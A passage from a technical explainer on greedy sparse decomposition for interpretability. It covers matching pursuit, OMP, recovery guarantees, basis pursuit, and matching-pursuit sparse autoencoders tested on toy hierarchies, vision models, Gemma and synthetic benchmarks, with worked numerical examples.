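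On a graphics processor the refit is awkward, because every activation in a batch has its own set of atoms and so its own system of equations. Gradient pursuit replaces the refit with a single downhill step. After picking an atom, it takes the inner products g of the chosen atoms with the residual, which the search has already computed, and forms the combined direction u = Sg, where the columns of S are the chosen atoms. It then adds λg to the coefficients and subtracts λu from the residual, with

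λ = (r·u)/(u·u)

This step size minimizes the error along u, so the new residual is orthogonal to u, though usually not to any single chosen atom. The extra work is one multiplication by S, with no equations to solve. Researchers have used gradient pursuit in place of the encoders of trained SAEs.

### A worked example

Take three atoms in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (1, 1)/√2, and suppose the network produces the activation

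x = d₁ + 0.8d₂ = (1, 0.8)

The inner products with x are 1 for d₁, 0.8 for d₂ and 1.8/√2 = 1.273 for d₃, so all three algorithms pick d₃ first. This pick accounts for 1.62 of the squared length of 1.64, or 98.8 per cent, although d₃ was not used to generate x. The residual is (0.1, −0.1).

It would be easy to mistake this residual for a weak feature that the dictionary lacks. In fact it comes entirely from the wrong first pick. If the activation is a·d₁ + b·d₂ and the algorithm starts with d₃, the residual is always

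((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2)

Across activations that contain both features, these residuals all lie on one line. PCA would find that line exactly, but the line only reflects the difference in strength between two features already in the dictionary.

In the second step, d₁ and d₂ tie, with inner products of 0.1 and −0.1, so rounding error or the order of the atoms in memory determines which one is picked. SAE coefficients are normally non-negative, so a user may want to ban negative coefficients, which leaves d₁ as the only candidate.

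| Algorithm | Negative coefficients | Decomposition | Final residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | allowed | 1.273d₃ + 0.1d₁ − 0.1d₂ | (0, 0) |
| Matching pursuit | banned | 1.273d₃ + 0.1d₁ | (0, −0.1) |
| OMP, if d₁ wins the tie | allowed | 1.131d₃ + 0.2d₁ | (0, 0) |
| OMP, if d₂ wins the tie | allowed | 1.414d₃ − 0.2d₂ | (0, 0) |
| OMP | banned | 1.131d₃ + 0.2d₁ | (0, 0) |

Matching pursuit with negative coefficients rebuilds x exactly but gives d₂, whose true strength is 0.8, a coefficient of −0.1. If negative coefficients are banned, it stops with a residual of (0, −0.1), because no atom has a positive inner product with that residual. OMP under the same ban gives the most misleading result. It returns two atoms with positive coefficients and no residual, which is as sparse as the true decomposition, but it omits d₂. Gradient pursuit approaches the same answer if it keeps adjusting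 the coefficients of d₁ and d₃ under the ban.

No algorithm could do better from x and the dictionary alone, because each of the three pairs of atoms reproduces x exactly. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) quotes the general rule that every combination of k atoms has a unique k-atom representation if and only if k is less than half the dictionary's spark. The spark is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. It is 3 here, so uniqueness is guaranteed only for k = 1.

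Tilting d₃ slightly out of the plane makes the answer unique. Let d₃ be (0.7, 0.7, 0.141) and x be (1, 0.8, 0), with d₁ and d₂ as before. The first pick is still d₃, which accounts for 96.8 per cent of x's squared length. OMP then adds d₁ and d₂, and its third refit gives coefficients of 1 for d₁, 0.8 for d₂ and 0 for d₃, removing d₃ from the decomposition. Stopping after two atoms would leave d₃ at 1.10, d₁ at 0.23 and no d₂. Matching pursuit can only cancel d₃ by picking it again with negative coefficients, so with the ban it never reaches the correct answer.

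### When the picks are guaranteed to be right

Suppose x is an exact combination of k atoms and no smaller number will do. Call these the right atoms and make them the columns of a matrix Φ. For any other atom ψ, the vector

Φ⁺ψ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀψ

contains the coefficients with which the right atoms best approximate ψ. Tropp's exact recovery condition is that the absolute values of these coefficients add up to less than 1 for every wrong atom:

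max over ψ of ‖Φ⁺ψ‖₁ < 1

If this holds, OMP finds the right atoms and their coefficients in k steps. The proof is short. As long as OMP has picked only right atoms, the residual is a combination of right atoms, so any part of ψ outside their span adds nothing to ψ·r. Writing φᵢ for the right atoms,

ψ·r = Σᵢ (Φ⁺ψ)ᵢ (φᵢ·r)

and therefore

|ψ·r| ≤ ‖Φ⁺ψ‖₁ · maxᵢ |φᵢ·r|

When the sum is below 1, every wrong atom scores lower than the best right atom, so the next pick is also right. OMP never repeats an atom, so it finds all k right atoms in k steps. By the same argument, matching pursuit also picks only right atoms, though it may need many more steps. If an approximate search accepts any atom that scores at least a fraction t of the best score, the sum must be below t for the same argument to work.

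In the flat three-atom example, Φ is the identity matrix and Φ⁺d₃ = (0.707, 0.707). The sum is 1.414, so the condition fails.

OMP can still decompose some activations correctly when the condition fails. Tropp proved a partial converse, that if k-atom representations are unique but the condition fails for some set of atoms, OMP fails on some combinations of those atoms. For x = d₁ + b·d₂ with b between 0 and 1, d₃ scores higher than d₁ only if b exceeds √2 − 1, about 0.414. At b = 0.3, both matching pursuit and OMP pick d₁, then d₂, and get both coefficients right. The risk of a wrong pick is greatest when features of similar strength occur together.

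Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, proved that some dictionaries contain sets of atoms that OMP never recovers. They also extended Tropp's guarantee to orthogonal least squares, which picks the atom that leaves the smallest error after the refit.

The exact recovery condition depends on the right atoms, which the user doesn't know in advance. Tropp therefore derived stricter conditions that depend only on the dictionary and k. The simplest uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. Recovery is certain for every combination of k atoms if

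k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example, μ is 0.707 and the limit is 1.21, so the guarantee covers one atom, while x contains two.

Coherence reflects only the worst pair. The Babel function, which Tropp calls cumulative coherence, adds up the overlaps between one atom and m others:

μ₁(m) = max over ψ and sets Λ of m other atoms of Σ |ψ·φ|, with φ running over Λ

Recovery is certain if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

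This holds because the inner products of a wrong atom with the k right ones add up to at most μ₁(k). Multiplying by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ increases that total by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)), so ‖Φ⁺ψ‖₁ is at most μ₁(k)/(1 − μ₁(k − 1)). The coherence bound follows because μ₁(m) is never more than mμ. For the three atoms, μ₁(1) = 0.707 and μ₁(2) = 1.414. Their sum is 2.12, so this condition fails as well.

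The Babel function can guarantee recovery of far more atoms than coherence can. Tropp gives an infinite dictionary in which atoms i and j overlap by (1/5)^|i−j|. Its coherence of 0.2 guarantees recovery for at most two atoms. But because its Babel function stays below 0.5 for every m, OMP recovers any finite combination of atoms.

For dictionaries the size of an SAE's, the coherence bound is weak. The coherence of N unit vectors in n dimensions is at least √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))), which is 0.0135 for 16,384 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. Even for a perfectly spaced dictionary of that size, the guarantee covers sums of at most 37 atoms, fewer than the L0 of about 60 in the SAE that Engels and colleagues examined. With random directions, the largest overlap is about 0.09, which lowers the limit to six. A single pair of atoms with an overlap of one third lowers it to one.

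Large overlaps do less harm if they are confined to small groups of atoms. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a result that matching pursuit can then recover the active components even if the dictionary is highly coherent overall. OMP also does better on average than in the worst case. *Sparse Approximation and Recovery by Greedy Algorithms* proves that it recovers random sparse signals with high probability. It is unclear how far this applies to activations, because a network's features don't occur at random. If two features usually appear together at similar strengths and the dictionary has an atom between them, the failure in the example becomes the usual result.

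### What the guarantees assume

These guarantees all concern the sparsest representation, which may not be the one the network uses. If the two features in the flat example are equally strong, x is (1, 1), and d₃ alone reproduces it with a coefficient of 1.414. A one-atom representation is within the coherence bound, so OMP is certain to return d₃. This is a success by the theorem's standard, even though the network combined d₁ and d₂.

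The theorems also assume the dictionary is known. An SAE's atoms are estimates of the network's directions, and the SAE may miss some of those directions. If an atom is 10 degrees away from the true direction, subtracting the best multiple of it leaves 17 per cent of the feature's strength in the residual. That remainder can raise the score of some other atom, which the algorithm then picks to correct the error.

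Exact sparsity is the least realistic assumption. Tropp calls it "completely academic", because exact combinations of fewer than n atoms make up a vanishingly small share of all possible vectors. For other vectors he proved a weaker guarantee. If μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, OMP's error after k steps satisfies

|error of OMP| ≤ √(1 + 6k) · |error of the best k-atom approximation|

For k = 20 the factor is 11, or 121 in squared length. If the best 20 atoms leave 1 per cent of the squared length unexplained, the bound guarantees only that OMP leaves at most 121 per cent, which is uninformative because OMP can never leave more than 100 per cent.

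The theorem behind this bound is more useful for judging individual picks. Suppose OMP has so far chosen only atoms from the best k-atom approximation. Under the same condition on μ₁, its next pick also belongs to that approximation as long as its current error is more than √(1 + 6k) times the approximation's error. OMP's error falls as it adds atoms, so this guarantee is more likely to cover early picks than late ones. Noise and missing atoms both increase the approximation's error, so the guarantee stops sooner.

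Davis and colleagues give another reason to distrust late picks. The residuals settle into what they call generic noise with respect to the dictionary. They also describe matching pursuits as chaotic maps, which means tiny differences between two inputs can grow into different sequences of atoms. In the second step of the example, d₁ and d₂ tie, so a negligible change decides which one OMP reports.

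### How slowly the residual can shrink

Even if the aim is only a small residual, a wrong first pick can add many steps. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) adapts an example by DeVore and Temlyakov in which the signal is a unit-length vector with ten equal entries followed by zeros. The dictionary contains the coordinate axes and one extra atom, whose first ten entries all equal some constant c and whose later entries are c, c/2, c/3 and so on.

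The extra atom's inner product with the signal is 0.927, compared with 0.316 for each of the ten axes that make up the signal, so matching pursuit picks the extra atom first. Subtracting its contribution removes 86 per cent of the signal's squared length, but also puts a non-zero value into every coordinate that was zero before. Later steps have to cancel those values one coordinate at a time. The error after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, although the ten axes would have rebuilt the signal exactly.

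Matching pursuit does worse on some other dictionaries. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (Klusowski and Siegel, 2023) considers signals that are weighted sums of atoms, with a limit on the total absolute weight. For any dictionary, some choice of t atoms approximates such a signal with an error of at most a constant times t^(−0.5), and OMP achieves this rate. Earlier papers had shown that matching pursuit's error falls at least as fast as about t^(−0.182). Klusowski and Siegel constructed dictionaries on which it falls essentially no faster, so this exponent can't be improved. In the worst case, halving the error takes OMP four times as many steps and matching pursuit about 45 times as many.

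They also show that matching pursuit's worst-case rate improves if each step subtracts only a fixed fraction of the coefficient. As the fraction approaches zero, the exponent in the known upper bound rises to about 0.305, but the constant in front grows without limit. Subtracting a smaller fraction means the first step removes less of the activation, but also does less damage if it picks the wrong atom.

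These rates describe worst cases in infinitely many dimensions. Tropp notes that matching pursuit eventually converges exponentially in a finite-dimensional space, but the pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.9 shows that this can still be slow. The rates also describe only the size of the residual, not whether the chosen atoms are right. In the worked example, the residual reached zero within three steps with the wrong atoms.

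Refitting prevents the endless corrections in DeVore and Temlyakov's example, but Chen found a similar one that defeats OMP. The signal s is again ten equal entries, scaled to unit length. The dictionary contains the ten axes that make up s, together with 1,014 decoys of the form

√0.2 · s + √0.8 · eᵢ

where each eᵢ is a different coordinate axis on which s is zero. Every decoy has an inner product of 0.447 with the signal, compared with 0.316 for a right atom. After OMP has picked m decoys and refitted, the squared length of the residual is

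0.8/(1 + 0.2(m − 1))

(Chen and colleagues print a square root in the denominator, which doesn't follow from their construction.) The refit lowers the scores of the right atoms and the unused decoys by the same factor, so the decoys still score higher. OMP picks all 1,014 decoys before it picks any right atom. After ten steps, when the ideal method would have finished, 29 per cent of the squared length remains. The exact recovery sum for each decoy is 1.414, the same as for d₃ in the flat three-atom example.

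### Fitting the atoms jointly, and other repairs

Chen and colleagues' alternative is basis pursuit, which chooses all the coefficients at once. Among all exact representations of x, it takes the one whose absolute coefficients have the smallest sum:

minimize Σ |aᵢ| subject to Da = x

Here D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms. Replacing the number of atoms with the sum of absolute values, called the ℓ₁ norm, turns an intractable search into a linear program. In Chen's example, no combination of the other atoms can cancel a decoy's eᵢ, so every exact representation must give the decoys zero weight. Basis pursuit therefore finds the ten right atoms.

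Joint fitting also helps when atoms are closely spaced. Chen and colleagues added two cosines with nearly equal frequencies and decomposed the sum using a dictionary of cosines with finely spaced frequencies. Matching pursuit first picked a frequency between the two and then made a long series of alternating corrections. Basis pursuit found both frequencies. It does better because it can drop an atom that looked good at first. OMP starts with no atoms and never removes one it has picked, whereas one way to solve basis pursuit's linear program is to start with n atoms and keep swapping poor ones for better ones.

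The drawback is cost. For signals of length 8,192, Chen and colleagues had to solve a linear program with 212,992 columns. Activations are also noisy, so in practice the user would minimize

½|x − Da|² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where λ sets the price of a non-zero coefficient. Standard solvers multiply by D and by its transpose in every iteration, which costs as much as two full searches, and they may need hundreds of iterations per activation. The penalty also makes the coefficients too small, by exactly λ each if the atoms are orthogonal. A least-squares refit on the selected atoms removes this bias.

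Basis pursuit also fails on the flat three-atom example. The true coefficients, 1 and 0.8, sum to 1.8, while those in 0.2d₁ + 1.131d₃ sum to only 1.33, so basis pursuit also chooses d₃. An atom that points between two features represents them together efficiently, whether the fit is greedy or joint. Tropp proved that his exact recovery condition is sufficient for basis pursuit as well as for OMP. When the condition fails, basis pursuit may still succeed, as it does with Chen's decoys, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

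A less expensive repair is to let OMP take backward steps, deleting an atom whenever this barely increases the error. If B is the inverse of the matrix of overlaps among the chosen atoms, deleting atom i and refitting the others increases the squared error by

aᵢ²/Bᵢᵢ

OMP can keep B up to date, so each check takes almost no extra computation, though deletions increase the total number of steps. In the tilted example, OMP's third refit gives d₃ a coefficient of zero, and a backward step then removes it without increasing the error. In the flat example, OMP stops at 1.131d₃ + 0.2d₁. Deleting d₃ would add 0.64 to the squared error and deleting d₁ would add only 0.02, so a backward step would remove d₁, the only correct atom.

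The simplest fix is to run matching pursuit to the end and then refit the coefficients once, by solving one small system of equations per activation. This corrects the amounts subtracted unless the chosen atoms are linearly dependent, as in the flat example after three picks, in which case infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Refitting also can't add an atom that the search missed.

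None of these repairs shows whether another set of atoms would have fitted just as well. To look for such alternatives, a user can compute the exact recovery sum for each unused atom, with the chosen atoms standing in for the correct ones, which are unknown. If the overlaps are stored, this takes about k²N multiplications, which for 60 atoms is roughly as many as one encoder pass. If every sum is below 1, no unused atom could outscore the chosen ones on any combination of them. In the flat example, OMP chose d₁ and d₃, and the sum for d₂ is 2.41 even though the residual is zero. A large sum doesn't prove that the choice is wrong, since the correct pair, d₁ and d₂, gives 1.41 for d₃. It shows which atoms could be substitutes, and the user needs evidence other than the quality of the fit to decide between them and the chosen atoms.

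## Learning the dictionary by peeling

The guarantees for matching pursuit assume a dictionary that already contains the right atoms. Nobody has such a dictionary for a large network, so the user has to learn one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces the matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE), which runs matching pursuit inside the training loop.

### An encoder made of subtractions

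An MP-SAE runs the matching pursuit loop for T steps instead of using an encoder matrix. It starts with the residual r = x − b, where b is a learned offset. The only change to the loop is that it picks the atom with the largest d·r instead of the largest |d·r|, so coefficients stay positive as long as some atom points towards the residual.

Training treats the T steps as T layers of a network, which is known as unrolling, and adjusts the atoms by gradient descent to shrink the final residual. If the picks are d₁, …, d_T, all of unit length, that residual is

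r_T = (I − d_T d_Tᵀ) … (I − d₁d₁ᵀ)(x − b)

For fixed picks this is a smooth function of the atoms, so gradient descent can improve all of them together.

For fixed picks, the residual is also a linear function of x. But different inputs lead to different picks, and each pick changes the scores that decide the next one. In an ordinary SAE, an atom's score is the same linear function of x for every input, and nonlinearity enters only when the SAE discards low scores. The MP-SAE paper therefore argues that its encoder can find features that no single linear map detects, and conjectures that these include some of the dark matter. The method still assumes that every feature has a direction, because its reconstruction is a weighted sum of fixed directions.

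They designed the MP-SAE for hierarchies of concepts. Earlier work had found that a general concept and the more specific ones under it tend to occupy orthogonal directions, while concepts at the same level overlap. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ·dⱼ = 0 whenever concepts i and j are on different levels

with no restriction within a level. Matching pursuit has a mild preference for picks of this kind. The residual is orthogonal to the last atom picked, so an atom that overlaps with it by ρ can score at most √(1 − ρ²) times the residual's length. That ceiling is 44 per cent for an overlap of 0.9 but still 87 per cent for an overlap of 0.5. Near-duplicates rarely follow each other, while moderate overlap costs an atom little.

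### A tree of twenty concepts

Ordinary SAEs have a known problem with hierarchies of features, called feature absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of one atom for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active atom by adding the first atom's direction to the "short" atom. The first atom then doesn't activate on "short", so it is wrong to interpret it as a detector for all words that start with S.

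Matryoshka SAEs address this by changing the loss. They choose several cut-offs m and minimize

Σₘ |x − x̂ₘ|²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m atoms. The early atoms have to reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* compares MP-SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, ReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest scores across a batch so that the number of active atoms can vary by input. The data came from 20 known concepts in 20 dimensions. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of those had three children each. A child could appear only with its parent and never with a sibling, so each input contained one or two concepts, 1.36 on average. The researchers first made all directions orthogonal, then added overlap only among concepts with the same position in the tree.

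With no overlap, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided this, but it gave siblings negative overlaps that the data did not have. The MP-SAE recovered every direction and coefficient, and did so again at an overlap of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered the overlaps only in part. At 0.9 all the methods did poorly. The MP-SAE kept the levels apart but lost the similarity among siblings.

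This is a clear success, but the data suit the method unusually well. They have as many dimensions as concepts, so there is no superposition, and every parent is exactly orthogonal to its children. The stopping rules also differed, since the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active atoms, while the MP-SAE could keep picking atoms until the residual's length fell below 0.05 or the set of chosen atoms stopped changing.

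### Results on vision models

The researchers then trained all but the Matryoshka SAE on the final layers of four vision models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), with 25 atoms per dimension. The MP-SAE reached a higher R² than the others at comparable L0 on all four models.

The matching pursuit SAE's dictionaries were less orthogonal than those of the other SAEs. Their Babel scores, which add up one atom's overlaps with several others, were higher for the whole dictionary but lower for the atoms active together on one input. This fits the idea that matching pursuit can keep similar atoms in a dictionary without using them together. The lower score for active atoms doesn't show that matching pursuit picked the right ones, because Tropp's exact recovery condition also covers the atoms left out, and a near-duplicate of a chosen atom could easily have been picked in its place.

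MP-SAEs also let the user change L0 after training. When a TopK SAE trained at one k is run with a much larger k, its error can rise, and a ReLU SAE's error levels off. The MP-SAE's error kept falling, both on DINOv2 and on a small language model trained on TinyStories. This helps a user who wants to set a target error, but it isn't evidence about features, because the energy identity guarantees that the error will keep falling for any dictionary of unit-length atoms.

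The last vision result concerns atoms learned from images and captions together, in CLIP and similar models. For each atom, the researchers computed

(average coefficient on images) / (average on images + average on captions)

In ordinary SAEs, most atoms scored near 0 or 1, meaning that text and images had separate atoms. The MP-SAE had many atoms with scores in between. The researchers suggest that early picks remove whatever marks an activation as an image or a caption, which leaves shared content for later picks. That is plausible, but a score of 0.5 means only that an atom is equally strong on both kinds of input. An atom for zebras in both pictures and text would score 0.5, but so would one that corrects small errors in both. To tell them apart, one would have to check whether an atom responds to both an image and that image's caption.

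### The test on Gemma

David Chanin, an interpretability researcher, got much less encouraging results from a language model. He trained MP-SAEs with about 32,000 atoms on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best in every case. They took about 24 hours to train, versus about 2 for the others, because each pick takes as much computation as a full encoder pass and he allowed up to 300 or 400 picks per activation. A version that made exactly 85 picks per activation trained more than three times as fast and reconstructed slightly better.

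However, all the MP-SAEs did clearly worse on sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a known property, such as the language of a text, from the coefficients of only k atoms. If the property has its own atom, a single atom should be enough. The MP-SAEs did worse at both k = 1 and k = 16.

They also showed far more absorption than the BatchTopK SAEs, while the Matryoshka SAEs showed the least. The standard absorption test uses the first letters of words. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the test as training a linear probe to find a letter's direction, selecting the atoms that best detect the letter, and counting the words on which those atoms fail. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a word as fully absorbed only if those atoms are inactive and some other atom supplies at least 40 per cent of the activation's projection onto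 the probe direction.

### Why greedy selection rewards a fused atom

Suppose a parent direction p and a child direction c are orthogonal, and the activation is x = ap + bc. A faithful dictionary contains p and c, while an absorbing one contains p and the fused atom f = (p + c)/√2.

This is the three-atom example again, with f as d₃. Matching pursuit therefore picks f first unless one strength is less than about 41 per cent of the other, and that pick leaves a residual with squared length (a − b)²/2. With strengths like those in the tree experiment, which had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, one pick of f leaves about 1.4 per cent of the squared length on average, while one pick from the faithful dictionary leaves about 41 per cent.

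Subtraction also lowers the parent's score from a to (a − b)/2, which is close to zero when the strengths are similar. In an ordinary SAE, p·x equals a whether or not the child is present, so to absorb the parent, the SAE has to learn a parent encoder row that points partly away from the child. In an MP-SAE, subtraction has the same effect without any learning, which may be why absorption is worse there.

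A second pick reverses the comparison, because the faithful dictionary then leaves no error, while p and f leave some unless the strengths are equal. Absorption therefore helps when picks are scarce. The MP-SAE had enough picks in the tree experiment, but an activation in Gemma may well contain more features than 85 picks can cover, so a pick saved on a parent and child can go to another feature.

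Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a similar trade-off for SAEs that pay a price λ per active atom. They consider k related concepts that are active together, and ask when one shared direction is cheaper than k separate atoms. Separate atoms cost kλ. If the shared direction costs λ and adds an error of α² per concept, it is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

which is the boundary they report. Here a shared direction replaces the specific atoms, whereas in the "short" example a specific atom takes over from the general one, but in both cases a high price on active atoms favours merging. Measurements on ordinary SAEs agree. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), absorption of first letters grew as the SAEs became wider and sparser.

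### Which explanation fits

The tree and Gemma experiments may disagree because picks are scarce. The tree's geometry may also contribute, because real networks have superposition and their parents and children may not be exactly orthogonal.

The absorption test could also be unfair to MP-SAEs. Their dictionaries can contain near-duplicates, so detecting one letter might be split among several similar atoms. The test could then count a near-duplicate as an absorbing atom even if it doesn't represent a more specific concept. Near-duplicates would also hurt sparse probing with one atom, but probing with 16 atoms should make up for most of that, and the MP-SAEs still did worse with 16.

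Sparse probing is also the better-tested measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. The version of sparse probing that Chanin had used on Gemma was the most reliable. On synthetic data with known features, the accuracy of sparse probes for single features correlated with the quality of the learned directions, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for probes using one atom and 0.76 for probes using four. Chanin left out the absorption metric because it measures one fault rather than overall quality.

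Training is a third possible cause. Chanin's code started the atoms at unit length but did not keep them there, and they became shorter at the lower L0. If an atom d has length m, subtracting (d·r)d leaves a fraction 1 − m² of the match in the residual, or 19 per cent for a length of 0.9. The residual is then no longer orthogonal to the last atom picked, as the argument for conditional orthogonality requires. The Gemma comparison also covers only one layer and a handful of SAEs.

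Deciding between these explanations requires data with superposition, a hierarchy and known features, so that no proxy metric is necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built such a benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees, and about 34 of all the features are active at a time. They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 atoms each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five random seeds. They scored the atoms' directions by matching each atom to a different true feature and averaging the overlaps. They also scored each atom's activity by how well it predicted when the atom's closest feature was active.

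The result resembled the one on Gemma. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both measures of feature recovery, while Matryoshka SAEs did best on recovery despite poor reconstruction. This pattern held when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchy, the correlations between features and how often features were active.

The most informative experiment varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256, which increases superposition. As superposition increased, the MP-SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, while the other SAEs explained less variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs exploit chance overlaps between features. Even among 4,096 random directions, the best match removes about 5 per cent of a residual's squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1 per cent in 1,536. An encoder that looks for a new match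 after every subtraction can benefit from such overlaps repeatedly.

Given this evidence, a faulty metric is unlikely to explain the failure. The evidence also shows that good results on a tree without superposition don't carry over to features in superposition. It's still unclear how much of the failure is due to absorption. The SAEs had only one atom for every four features, so even a perfect training method would have had to leave out or merge some features. The MP-SAEs also made a fixed number of picks, unlike those in the tree experiment. A better test would use the same trees with enough atoms for every feature, vary the number of picks and the overlap between parents and children separately, and count how often a parent's atom isn't picked when the parent is present. Until someone runs that test, users who need interpretable atoms have little reason to start with an MP-SAE, however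 well it reconstructs.

### A dictionary of real activations

A dictionary can also grow greedily, without gradient descent. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use recorded activations as atoms. ITDA starts with a few common activations and goes through the rest of the data. It decomposes each new activation x with matching pursuit, and if

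|x − x̂|² > τ

it scales x to unit length and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold τ gives a larger dictionary and a smaller error.

Training an ITDA dictionary takes about 1 per cent of the time and data that an SAE needs. On GPT-2 small, each dictionary took 8 minutes to train, while an SAE took two to eight hours. Leask and colleagues could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a single consumer graphics card, though collecting the activations from such large models still takes a lot of compute. On two small Pythia models, ITDA usually preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than SAEs.

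Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. One atom from Llama 70B comes from the word "surprising" and responds most strongly to words of surprise. Another comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help and responds to offers of help, which you couldn't guess from the token alone. Because an activation contains everything the network represents at that point, every ITDA atom is a fused atom, and a large coefficient means that two activations are similar without showing in what respect.

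The labels are more useful for comparing models, because two models can share a prompt and token even if their activation spaces have nothing in common. Leask and colleagues divided the number of labels that two dictionaries share by the number that appear in either, and used this ratio to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting points. They identified the correct layer 88 per cent of the time for the small version and 89 per cent for the medium one, compared with 87 and 78 per cent for the best earlier method.

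### When the order of the parts is real

Peeling always returns an ordered list. The order usually comes from the algorithm, but in one case the network itself depends on it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30. These networks read tokens one by one and keep everything in a single vector. While repeating a sequence, the network receives each token it produces as its next input.

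The smallest networks use the same direction for a token at every position and mark the position by size. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In their toy version, each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before, so the sequence A, B, A becomes

h = A + 0.4B + 0.16A

Each scale is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first token, A, dominates. After producing A, the network can subtract it and find B as the largest remaining component, then subtract 0.4B and find the last A.

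Ordinary matching pursuit would decode this code incorrectly. If A and B are orthogonal unit vectors, its first step subtracts 1.16A, which removes the first and third tokens together. Successive subtraction works only if the known scale of each position determines how much to subtract.

To find out what the trained networks do, the researchers tried to change one or more tokens in the stored vector and checked whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. They tested three hypotheses about the storage: a separate linear subspace for each position, a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and an onion. For the onion, they replaced a token at position j with

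h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

where e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, sⱼ is a learned scale for each entry at position j, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

| Size of the vector | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit works: subspace per position | Edit works: subspace per pair | Edit works: onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
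| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion column alone is weak evidence, because the edit also works in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. For the two smallest sizes, the case depends on the failure of both linear alternatives and on a second set of tests, in which Csordás and colleagues trained several readouts to recover the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional vector. A linear readout succeeded 1 per cent of the time and a small nonlinear network 4 per cent. A recurrent decoder reached 25 per cent without receiving its own outputs and 98 per cent when it received them. A readout that explicitly subtracted one scaled token at a time reached 97 per cent.

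They also trained networks that never receive their own outputs while repeating. At size 64, these networks solved the task perfectly but stored pairs of tokens in linear subspaces. Edits to those subspaces worked 95 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the onion edit. So the network learned an onion code only when receiving its own outputs allowed it to remove each token in turn during decoding. The researchers studied only small recurrent networks on an artificial task and did not test whether transformers learn such codes.

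For an MP-SAE, the order of the parts has no comparable support. In the tree experiment, parents and children had strengths drawn from the same distribution. Because the order reflects size, even an MP-SAE with a perfect dictionary would pick the child before the parent about half the time, although the child can't occur without the parent.

Picking atoms by size can happen to order them from general to specific. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that the MP-SAE tended to pick atoms resembling whole digits first and pen strokes later. After two picks, it had reconstructed the overall shape of a zero with a stroke inside it. A whole digit covers more of the image than a stroke does, so greedy selection would favour it whether or not it is more general. A whole digit is also a sum of strokes, so its atom is another fused one.

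The order in which matching pursuit extracts the parts also doesn't reveal the order in which the network computed them. If one layer adds p to an activation and a later layer adds c, the sum is the same as if c had been added first, and matching pursuit is given only the sum. A user has to compare activations from different layers to recover the network's order. Showing that the network itself peels requires the kind of evidence that Csordás and colleagues collected: readouts that fail in one pass but succeed by subtraction, and edits to a single part that change only the matching part of the output.

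## Removing a dominant component first, and measuring what is left

The order usually has no deeper meaning when peeling ranks parts by size, but there is a good case for removing one component first when it is so large that it distorts everything fitted alongside it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component, PC1, accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

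PC1 dominates because of massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce these values, and they create attention sinks, which are tokens that later positions attend to regardless of what those tokens are. Leaving out the first position lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays above 99 per cent.

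### Why training runs disagree

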